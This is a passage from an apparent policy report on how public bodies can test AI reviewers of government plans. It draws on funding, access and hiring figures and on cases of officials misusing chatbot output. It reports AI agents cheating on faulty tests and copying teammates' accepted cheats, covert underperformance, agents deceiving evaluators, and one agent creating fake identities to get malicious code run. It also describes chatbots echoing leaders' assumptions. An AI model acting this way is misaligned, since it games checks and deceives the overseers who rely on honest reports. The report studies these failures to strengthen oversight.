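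Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructed them not to cheat. Of the agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

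In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record then cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat.

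Vaid's experiments all involved programming, so applying their results to plan review is a guess. The equivalent of cheating there might be marking a reference as checked because its title looks real. It seems sensible to keep AI reviewers from seeing one another's work until each has submitted its findings, and to remove bad reviews from any shared record, since labelling them as rejected may not be enough.

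### Testing a reviewer before relying on it

The results differ so much between models and tasks that a ministry should test the reviewers it means to use, on plans like those it expects to receive. The most direct test is to plant flaws in sound plans and count how many the reviewer reports. *EduPanel* (2026) used a similar method with 12 experts who rated teaching videos with AI help, replacing some of the AI's scores with deliberate errors and leaving 80 correct ones as controls. A test of AI reviewers also needs controls, because a reviewer that objects to every paragraph will catch every planted flaw even if it can't tell flawed paragraphs from sound ones.

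The ministry should keep the test plans secret, or a supplier could train its model to find those particular flaws. It should also send some through the normal queue, so that neither the AI reviewer nor the official reading its report can tell them from real plans. The official needs testing too because a person may overlook what the AI system found or accept what it missed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people checking the work of AI agents missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends explicit tests of reviewing ability for this reason, instead of taking a reviewer's presence as proof of control.

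A ministry can use past decisions with known outcomes to test how well an AI reviewer judges a plan's likely effects, which planted flaws test less well. The reviewer would read each old plan and estimate the probability that it met its target. The ministry would then calculate a Brier score, which measures how far those probabilities were from the actual outcomes. A model's training data may include the results of famous reforms, so the best cases are unpublished or had outcomes that became known only after its training ended. The ministry needs dozens of cases, because a sensible plan can fail through bad luck.

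Using unrelated models as reviewers is worthwhile if they miss different flaws. In the study by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. In the panels of copies, the minority gave way to the majority more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so the difference in models may not explain the whole improvement. A ministry can test its own reviewers by giving them all the same planted flaws and counting the flaws that none of them catch.

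Running the reviewers on government machines would keep secret plans away from suppliers and stop a supplier from changing the model after the test. Officials could also repeat a review months later with the same version. Government hosting would not remove a bias that the model acquired in training, and models that anyone can download are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. Each new version needs a new test, since OpenAI's earlier model had shown essentially no covert underperformance.

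### An invented example: 50 planted flaws

All the numbers here are invented. A ministry plants 50 serious flaws, one each in 50 old plans that its experts consider sound. The AI reviewer reports 40 and misses ten, a miss rate of 20%. With only 50 flaws, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which Srinivasan and colleagues used for their agents' behaviour, gives a reasonable range:

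(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate, 0.2, n is the number of flaws, 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 11% to 33%. The ministry then looks at each type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Planted | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 20 | 1 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| Unlawful or infeasible step | 10 | 1 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
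| Effect that would not follow | 10 | 3 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Omission | 10 | 5 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| All | 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |

The overall rate depends on the mix of flaws the ministry chose. If half the serious flaws in real plans are omissions, a fifth are false premises, a fifth are mistaken effects and a tenth are unlawful or infeasible steps, the same reviewer would miss about 33% of them. The ministry should probably give the search for omissions to people with a checklist.

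Suppose, as before, that 30% of plans have a serious flaw, and that the reviewer passes every sound plan. With a miss rate of 20%, a plan that passes has an 8% chance of being flawed. Across the interval for the miss rate, from 11% to 33%, that chance rises from about 5% to 12%. That risk may be acceptable for a pilot that the ministry can cancel, but not for a blockade.

Another reviewer that missed only six of the 50 would have an interval of 6% to 24%, so the test could not show which was better. With 200 flaws and the same 20% miss rate, the interval would narrow to between 15% and 26%. Even a reviewer that missed none of the 50 might have a true miss rate of up to 7%.

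These intervals account only for the chance error from a small sample. Real flaws may also be subtler than the ones officials think of planting. A capable AI system could write subtler ones, and experts could confirm these more easily than find them, because they would know exactly what had changed. This method would not work for the peace plan, because if someone changed the plan to move the radar station six kilometres inland instead of four, no expert could say whether the change had added a flaw or removed one.

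## Can public bodies get the people, money, access and time?

To test an AI reviewer by planting flaws in old plans, a ministry needs experts to choose the plans and insert the flaws, computers to run the reviewer, and a copy of the model that the supplier cannot change. Governments publish little about what they spend on judging plans, but figures are available for the institutes that test AI models. A plan review body would compete with those institutes for AI specialists and depend on the same few companies, so the institutes' experience is a reasonable guide.

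### Budgets of the testing institutes

The American centre, CAISSI, received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI work, including "up to" $10 million on the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. CAISSI also has a $10 million loan, paid over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of that loan.

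Britain's AISI has about £66 million a year and received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion article in Mint. In October the government promised another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify how many years this will cover.

Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets differ. Transformer wrote in July that AISI had almost six times CAISSI's funding and more than three times its staff. An Associated Press report in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), put CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The loan explains most of the difference. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million,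 which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million. The Associated Press may have used a slightly lower British figure or another exchange rate.

A bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would allow CAISSI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the centre would need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that Obernolte proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Transformer's sources gave another reason, a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

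Passing the bill would not by itself provide the money, because Congress approves spending separately. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills for fiscal year 2027 on 12 November, six weeks after that year began.

### What plan review might cost

Obernolte's $100 million is an estimate for testing models. The budget of the Office of Technology Assessment is a rough guide to the cost of reviewing plans. The office cost $22 million a year and had 200 jobs when Congress closed it in 1995. That is $110,000 per job, or perhaps $240,000 at today's prices, so $10 million a year would now pay for about 42 people.

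The review of the invented electricity plan took 156 person-hours. A staff of 42, each working 1,600 hours a year and spending half that time on reviews, could complete about 215 reviews of that size a year. They would need the other half to maintain simulators, collect data and keep up with the technology. But the Office of Technology Assessment produced about three dozen reports a year, which works out to more than five years of one person's work per report. At that depth, 42 people would finish seven or eight reviews a year.

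Assessing a plan to ration electricity for six weeks would cost close to the first figure, and assessing a plan to rebuild the whole grid would cost close to the second. Neither figure includes computing, and a good simulator of a national economy may cost more than the staff who use it. A rich country could still afford several such bodies, which suggests money is not the hardest resource to get.

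### Pay, hiring and security clearance

Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*. At that rate, it spends CAISSI's annual $10 million in a little over seven hours. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because an AI company has to build and run its models, while a reviewer only has to find their faults. But both want to hire some of the same people.

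Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte's hearing that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. Kratsios wants them to join the government for "tours of duty". The administration's US Tech Force already recruits people from industry for two years, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

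Brookings also describes slow hiring, especially for jobs that need a security clearance, and application rules that favour people who already know the system. Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, the federal government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, compared with 318 AI-related listings in 2024. It also cut staff in early 2025, and recent recruits were the easiest to dismiss, though Brookings could not establish how many AI specialists left.

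A two-year tour brings in people who know how the latest models fail. It suits plan review less well, because a regulation takes years to show results and the reviewer leaves before learning whether their judgement was right. A reviewer who expects to return to a supplier may also hesitate to criticise it. A review body could reduce both problems by keeping a permanent core of staff who record every prediction, and by barring people on tours from reviewing plans written by their former employer's systems.

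Security clearance matters most for foreign policy, since reviewers of the peace plan would need to see intelligence about the six governments. If the plan depends on how a militia pays its soldiers, the body cannot find an expert on militia finances and clear them within the month. It would have to clear a panel in advance, including people it may never call. Some good candidates might not qualify, because foreign nationals generally find it harder to get clearance. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes AISI's experts as coming from around the world.

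The pay gap would affect a smaller share of staff at a plan review body than at CAISSI, which tests models. Only one member of the team that checked the electricity plan was an AI specialist, and AI companies are not competing to hire most of the others.

### Europe and countries with smaller budgets

In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that filter job applicants. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) points out that the Act makes national authorities responsible for encouraging innovation, explaining the law, supervising companies and punishing violations, all at once. They must also provide *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The original deadline for these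 was August 2026.

Ahern compared the preparations of all 27 member states in June 2025 and found considerable challenges in building the capacity to run sandboxes. About 70% of member states had a sandbox for financial technology in 2024, and the rest may have lacked the expertise, staff or money. Sandboxes also take up a lot of a regulator's time and help only a few companies. An authority that has trouble running a sandbox would struggle to review AI-generated plans as well.

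The shortage is worse in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count only two countries from these regions, Kenya and Singapore, among the 11 members of the international network of AI safety institutes. Those institutes have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, and they study the most advanced models rather than systems that governments already use. Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but less than half of one percent of that, at most about $21 million, is for oversight. Britain, by contrast, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

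Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the underlying problem is funding, because auditors will appear once somebody requires audits and pays for them. They want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of their money. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned and published an audit of a system that predicts when Brazilian hospital patients will get worse. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would benefit from this policy, since their own organisation carries out audits. The policy could also work for plans. For example, a bank that lends money for an AI-written irrigation plan could pay for a review before it releases the loan. Funding would not always be enough, however. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access to it.

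Smaller countries can also use testing software that others have built. The AI Security Institute took two years to build its software for testing models, and now shares much of it so that other organisations can set up their own version. A ministry could use those tools to test an AI reviewer. It would still need local people to review the irrigation plan, because shared software doesn't contain local knowledge such as which wells run dry in March.

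### Access to models

AISI can test models before release because the companies give it access. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

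By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited talks with the US government for this access but warned that nobody "reliant on someone else's technology" could treat it as permanent. AISI was already the best-funded institute of its kind, so a larger budget would not have prevented the dispute.

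A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but that the result is licensing in practice, since the government also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. American officials can therefore put strong pressure on a company without a law that entitles testers to see its models. In September, President Trump asked companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor them.

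European law goes further. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU and, in some circumstances, access to the model itself. Britain plans new legal duties to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. These would help investigators after something has gone wrong, but would not give AISI a right to test a model beforehand.

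Reviewers of a plan need the prompts, the logs and a working copy of the model version that wrote it. Seeing the model 30 days early would not help them much, because the ministry will usually have used one that is already on sale. As a customer, the ministry can insist on all three before it signs the contract, which is leverage that AISI lacks.

A contract may not guarantee access to a model when the supplier is in another country. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If a British ministry had received a plan from one of those models the day before the block, its reviewers could not have rerun the model until the block ended. A ministry could protect itself by requesting the reruns it is most likely to need at the same time as it commissions the plan.

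### Unreleased models and dependence on suppliers

The 30-day window applies only when a company intends to release a model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) points out that advanced models may do harm before release, through misuse inside the company, theft or their own actions. Unreleased models can also affect government decisions, as the lattice results from an internal version of Claude did.

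Outsiders do get to test some of these systems. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had behaved deceptively in its tests, and Narayan told The Indian Express that the versions it tested were not available to the public. AISI has also tested the monitoring that AI companies use internally. The companies cooperated with this work, so a company could probably withhold a model from any regulator if it wanted to.

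If a company used an unreleased model to write a strategy for a government, reviewers could read the text but could not change a premise and run the model again. A government could refuse to consider plans from models its reviewers cannot run. This would exclude some good plans, perhaps including the best ones. The government could allow exceptions for plans whose steps reviewers understood, since they could assess those without running the model.

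Reviewers may also depend on the supplier for their own tools. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to HM Treasury. The credits may let the lab do far more research. If a body that reviews plans accepted the same offer, it would be using the suppliers' models, at their expense, to check plans that those models had written.

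Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the US government's fully operational AI uses for which agencies reported who built them. Officials who did not build a system will find it harder to tell whether a supplier has given them the complete logs.

### Time to review models and plans

Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). If the US government had taken 30 days to test each model before release, it would have been testing all four at once in the last week of August. September may have been unusually busy. But even if the leading companies together released only one model a week, a government that tested each for 30 days would be testing about four at any time.

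Budgets move much more slowly. Brookings reports that US agencies begin planning their spending a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the length of some cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, that length would grow almost fivefold (2^(18/8)) between the start of planning and the start of the fiscal year. The AI Security Institute has since reported faster doubling.

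Good tests also take more time and computing power than quick ones. AISI found that agents' measured abilities changed when it raised the limit on their computing power, so a short test can make a model look weaker than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber skills, so staff cannot simply accept the scores. In August it disclosed a more serious incident, in which one agent created fake online identities to persuade a person to let it run malicious code on a live website.

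On 1 October, AISI published an account of security changes to its own evaluations and the work that remains. On 12 October, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices that AI companies most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes this second publication as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. AISI, the world's best-funded testing institute, was therefore still improving its methods while it tested each new generation of models.

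A ministry has more control over the time it spends on plans, because it can decide how many to consider. If Gemini wrote a first draft in 20 minutes, the US Department of Transportation would have almost all of its 30-day target left to check it. A team like the one that reviewed the electricity plan would need about a week once it had its data and tools, so the department could review a draft, correct it and review it again. Officials may instead use the faster drafting to shorten the deadline. A legal minimum review period, with an exception for emergencies, would prevent that.

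### What small expert teams have achieved

AISI's record is the best argument that a public body does not need a company's budget. The government created it in 2023, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse, Beaumont reports. In their documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the companies credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, according to Transformer. The comparison is imperfect because the companies choose what to list and CAISI may report some of its findings privately.

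Companies have also made their models' safety rules harder to get around while working with AISI. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around them rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some method.

Cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice results in two weeks, which is also encouraging because no government had to train them first. A standing panel of specialists in energy, health or trade might be just as quick.

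This record is mostly evidence of skill at testing models. AISI's testers know they have succeeded when a model does something it should refuse to do, and they can show the company exactly how they did it. A reviewer who predicts that haulage firms will cut their prices in 2031 has no comparable way to show that the prediction is right. The ten achievements in Beaumont's review of 2025 include exercises that prepared officials for future AI capabilities, but no review of a ministry's plan. Few public bodies have shown that they can judge such plans well. To do so, a body would have to publish its predictions about many plans and later compare them with the results, which could take a decade for regulations.

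### What money would fix and what needs law

More money would pay for computers, simulators, a panel of experts with security clearances and a larger permanent staff. It would do less to speed up hiring, which is slowed by civil service rules and security checks. In the United States, CAISI has lost staff and has no permanent head. A law establishing it permanently could help it recruit, because people may be more willing to leave a well-paid job for an office that the next administration cannot easily close.

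Reviewers need legal powers, not just money, to see a model that its developer wants to keep private or to make a minister wait for their report. Access to the prompts and logs behind a government's own plans is easier to secure, because ministries can write it into their contracts now.

Legal duties also need people to enforce them. The White House budget office requires agencies to report how they test and monitor AI that serves as the main basis for important decisions. Brookings found that in 2025, more than 85% of such uses already in operation lacked some of the required information.

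## Do decision-makers act on the evaluation?

Ministers could ignore the advice of a review body that has enough staff, data and legal power to judge a plan well. Whether they do depends largely on why officials turned to AI. Some officials want to know whether a claim is true and will change course if a reviewer shows that it is false. Others have already decided what to do and want to justify it or do it sooner. Both motives appear in American cases from 2025 and 2026, in which AI systems produced an intelligence report, labels for a list of grants and drafts of regulations. All of these are easier to check than a foreign policy strategy, so officials had less excuse for not checking them.

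### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the warning was false and that the mistake came from a chatbot.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells the CNN story. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined this with public sources and with intercepted signals from classified databases, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to rewrite the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

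Israel National News reported in *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* that four people told CNN the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off.

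All of this rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the military made before the report reached the people planning the operation. At each step, however, a fairly simple check could have caught the error:

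| Step | Check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|
| The analyst asks a chatbot about the cargo | Compare the answer with the manifest, or ask a specialist in nuclear materials |
| The chatbot combines public and secret sources | Find the source that supports the identification and read it |
| AI rewrites the finding as a standard report | Label the AI's part and have a second analyst approve it |
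| The report circulates | Ask the Pacific branch whether its information supports the conclusion |
| The military prepares to board | Trace the main claim to its source before aircraft take off |

Officials made something like the last check only after the aircraft were already flying. It required somebody to look at the evidence behind the report, not a better AI system or a large staff. The reason they looked isn't public. If the military routinely takes a closer look before any boarding, its check works but comes dangerously late. If officials looked only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through.

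The standard format may have done as much harm as the chatbot. Officers are used to treating such reports as reliable, and each reader can assume that someone earlier has checked the contents, so a claim can pass through several competent people without any of them examining it. To take invented numbers, if five people handle a false report in turn and each has a 30% chance of questioning it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the official format lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance that anyone questions the report falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

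US officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation. In September, three senior Democratic senators asked for investigations by inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, with unrestricted access to the records. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* says their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated geographical data in a strike at Minab in Iran, but notes that the senators' material does not independently establish that this happened.

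Information that could prevent a mistake may also never reach the people making the decision. The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note that one of them was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field for two decades, so few people may have been left to do that checking.

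### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The analyst in the ship case may have shown this bias. The officers who received the report probably did not, because they seem to have learned only at the end that AI was involved. They trusted what looked like ordinary intelligence work. Training them to be wary of chatbots would not have helped unless the report had been labeled as AI-assisted.

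Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in an experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could accept or reject suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If officials behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers than no course. The participants were members of the public, though, and identifying an aircraft is a much smaller task than judging a plan.

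Evidence from officials is more reassuring. In experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually careful. The algorithm in the experiment gave a prediction, whereas a chatbot can also give a page of fluent reasons.

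Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts, who are more used to AI tools, may trust them too easily, and that AI increases the pressure to publish quickly. This is opinion rather than measurement, and older colleagues often say such things about younger ones. An analyst who has an hour to deliver a report will skip the call to Hawaii even if they distrust AI. Time pressure therefore seems the more useful explanation, because a commander can reduce it.

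### The humanities grants

In the ship case, officials wanted to know what the cargo was, and they stopped when they learned the report was wrong. The people who cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025 had little interest in being corrected. The grants, worth over $100 million, came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for books, films, museums and research.

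Two young staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting group at the time, selected the humanities grants to cut. President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, one of the two, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and be under 120 characters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term.

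Asking whether a grant related "at all" to DEI encouraged ChatGPT to answer yes. It flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event affected Black civil rights. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's whole analysis of a study of the plastics industry was "#DEI". DOGE adopted such answers as its reasons for ending grants. Not every cancellation was based on them, since the two staff members also targeted grants that they thought added to the national debt.

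Experts had already reviewed these projects. Applications normally pass through a panel of specialists, the agency's staff and a council of 26 private citizens before they reach the agency's head. The judgment in the case that followed, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), records testimony that the agency's heads accepted the council's advice more than 90% of the time. DOGE's staff acknowledged that they had not examined any applications, according to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*.

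They also overruled Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman and the one person whose job was to decide. McDonald did not think that an anthology of stories by Soviet Jewish writers about the Holocaust was either DEI or a waste of money, but DOGE cancelled the anthology's grant anyway. According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, DOGE's staff pressed McDonald to "move faster" and themselves put his signature on the cancellation letters.

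A better evaluation would probably not have saved the grants. KSL's *Judge rules humanities grant terminations by DOGE were unlawful, discriminatory* quotes a passage in which the judge, Colleen McMahon, wrote that DOGE did not care whether a grant lacked scholarly merit. A more accurate AI system might have spared the whaling museum. But it would also have listed projects about minorities more accurately, and cancelling those would still have been unconstitutional.

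### What the court could and could not do

In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the government was responsible for the classifications.

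The record of the prompts helped the scholars win. In March 2026, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, filed documents and sworn testimony describing the ChatGPT process (ACLS, 2026). Ascher points out that courts very rarely get such direct evidence of an official's motive, because people who intend to discriminate don't usually write it down. But an official who uses a chatbot has to write instructions, and these can survive in its logs.

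The ruling came 13 months after the cancellations. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had won $60,000 to write a book about a 1962 temple theft. She says the terms required her to take a year's leave from her job. DOGE cancelled the grant four weeks before it was due to start. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but not to pay immediately, and in July it was still unclear when the money would arrive, according to *NEH announces $41M in new grants* (Veltman, 2026). The administration's proposed 2027 budget would abolish the agency.

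The ruling may also be narrower than the headlines suggest. McMahon's judgment rests on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority, not on the plaintiffs' separate argument that it was arbitrary to cancel grants in bulk without considering each one. It therefore doesn't settle what happens when an agency with the proper authority adopts an AI system's work unread for a lawful purpose. For example, a ministry that adopted the rail freight plan this way would not violate anyone's freedom of speech.

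### Rules that are "good enough"

That unsettled question matters for the US Department of Transportation, whose general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted Gemini to draft regulations that were "good enough". According to Ascher's article on the ProPublica story, Zerzan told colleagues that they did not even need "a very good rule" and were "flooding the zone". One supporter of the plan dismissed the detailed justifications that accompany rules as "word salad". Staff feared their job would shrink to proofreading.

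"Good enough" is a reasonable standard for some rules, such as one that changes the deadline for a form, but a poor one for rules on inspecting aircraft or pipelines. In either case, a reviewer who tells Zerzan that a draft is mediocre won't stop him from going ahead with it. Better evaluation changes a decision only if the decision-maker thinks quality matters or expects consequences if the work is poor.

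Courts can strike down a rule that ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the evidence. An agency must also defend any model it used to inform the rule. Ascher, a lawyer for an advocacy group, thinks opponents could reasonably argue that an agency fails in its legal duties when it only proofreads an AI draft, but acknowledges that no court has tested the argument.

This protection weakens as the number of rules grows. Suppose a department issues 100 poor rules in a year, and its opponents can afford to challenge 20 and win 15. The other 85 rules stay in force. If the department had issued only ten, the same opponents could have challenged them all. An official who wants many rules quickly may therefore accept losing some cases, and some of the unchallenged drafts will contain unnoticed errors.

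Ascher would let agencies use AI to review research or find weaknesses in a draft, but only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully check the result. This limit is sensible, and it would rule out the peace plan. But it would not restrain an official who is content to issue rules without such checks, unless a court or legislature required them.

### Advice that agrees with the leader

DOGE's question more or less presupposed its answer. Heads of government could run into the same problem unintentionally. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Human advisers can flatter too, but a president usually knows which ones are ambitious and may hear advisers disagree with one another.

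In October 2026 two Democratic members of Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to the White House about reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company (FedScoop, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). Trump reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has shown that Grok's answers affected what Trump did, and asking a chatbot for a second opinion could be harmless or even useful.

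Staff can easily test whether a forecast merely reflects what the leader expects. They could put the same question to the system three times, once neutrally, once suggesting that the leader expects Venezuelans to celebrate, and once suggesting that the leader expects riots. If the forecast changes to match the hint, the leader has learned nothing about Venezuela. If it stays the same, it may still be wrong, but it isn't just repeating the leader's view. Somebody then has to tell the leader the result, which may be the hardest part.

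A coherent plan can also hide a choice between conflicting goals that no person made. Suppose a general wants to capture a port within a week and keep its cranes working. If human planners found that they couldn't do both, they would normally ask the general which matters more. An AI system might instead write a plan that is supposed to achieve both but includes bombing the cranes' power station on the third day. The general might approve it without noticing that it sacrifices the cranes for speed. Arguments among planning staff are slow and irritating, but they bring such conflicts to the person with the authority to settle them.

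Human staffs also hide conflicts between goals, especially when the general is bad-tempered. With an AI-generated plan, reviewers could ask for a separate page that lists each pair of conflicting goals, which goal the plan puts first, and who made that choice. Where the entry is "nobody", the general could see that a decision is still needed.

### CAISSI and the White House

Reviewers inside government can also lose their influence or their ability to speak publicly, as CAISI's recent history shows. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became its director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The next director resigned after a few months. The head of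 NIST now also runs CAISI.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. The White House had already made the centre remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Musk's AI company. A national security memorandum published that month named security officials, but not the centre, in its section on AI threats. Some officials saw a struggle over who would control model testing, and complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

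Anthropic withdrew two models that month because of export controls from the Commerce Department, which the centre is part of. Because the centre's public reports had stopped, outsiders could not compare the department's decision with new findings from the government's testers. In August, Congress began asking about the missing reports.

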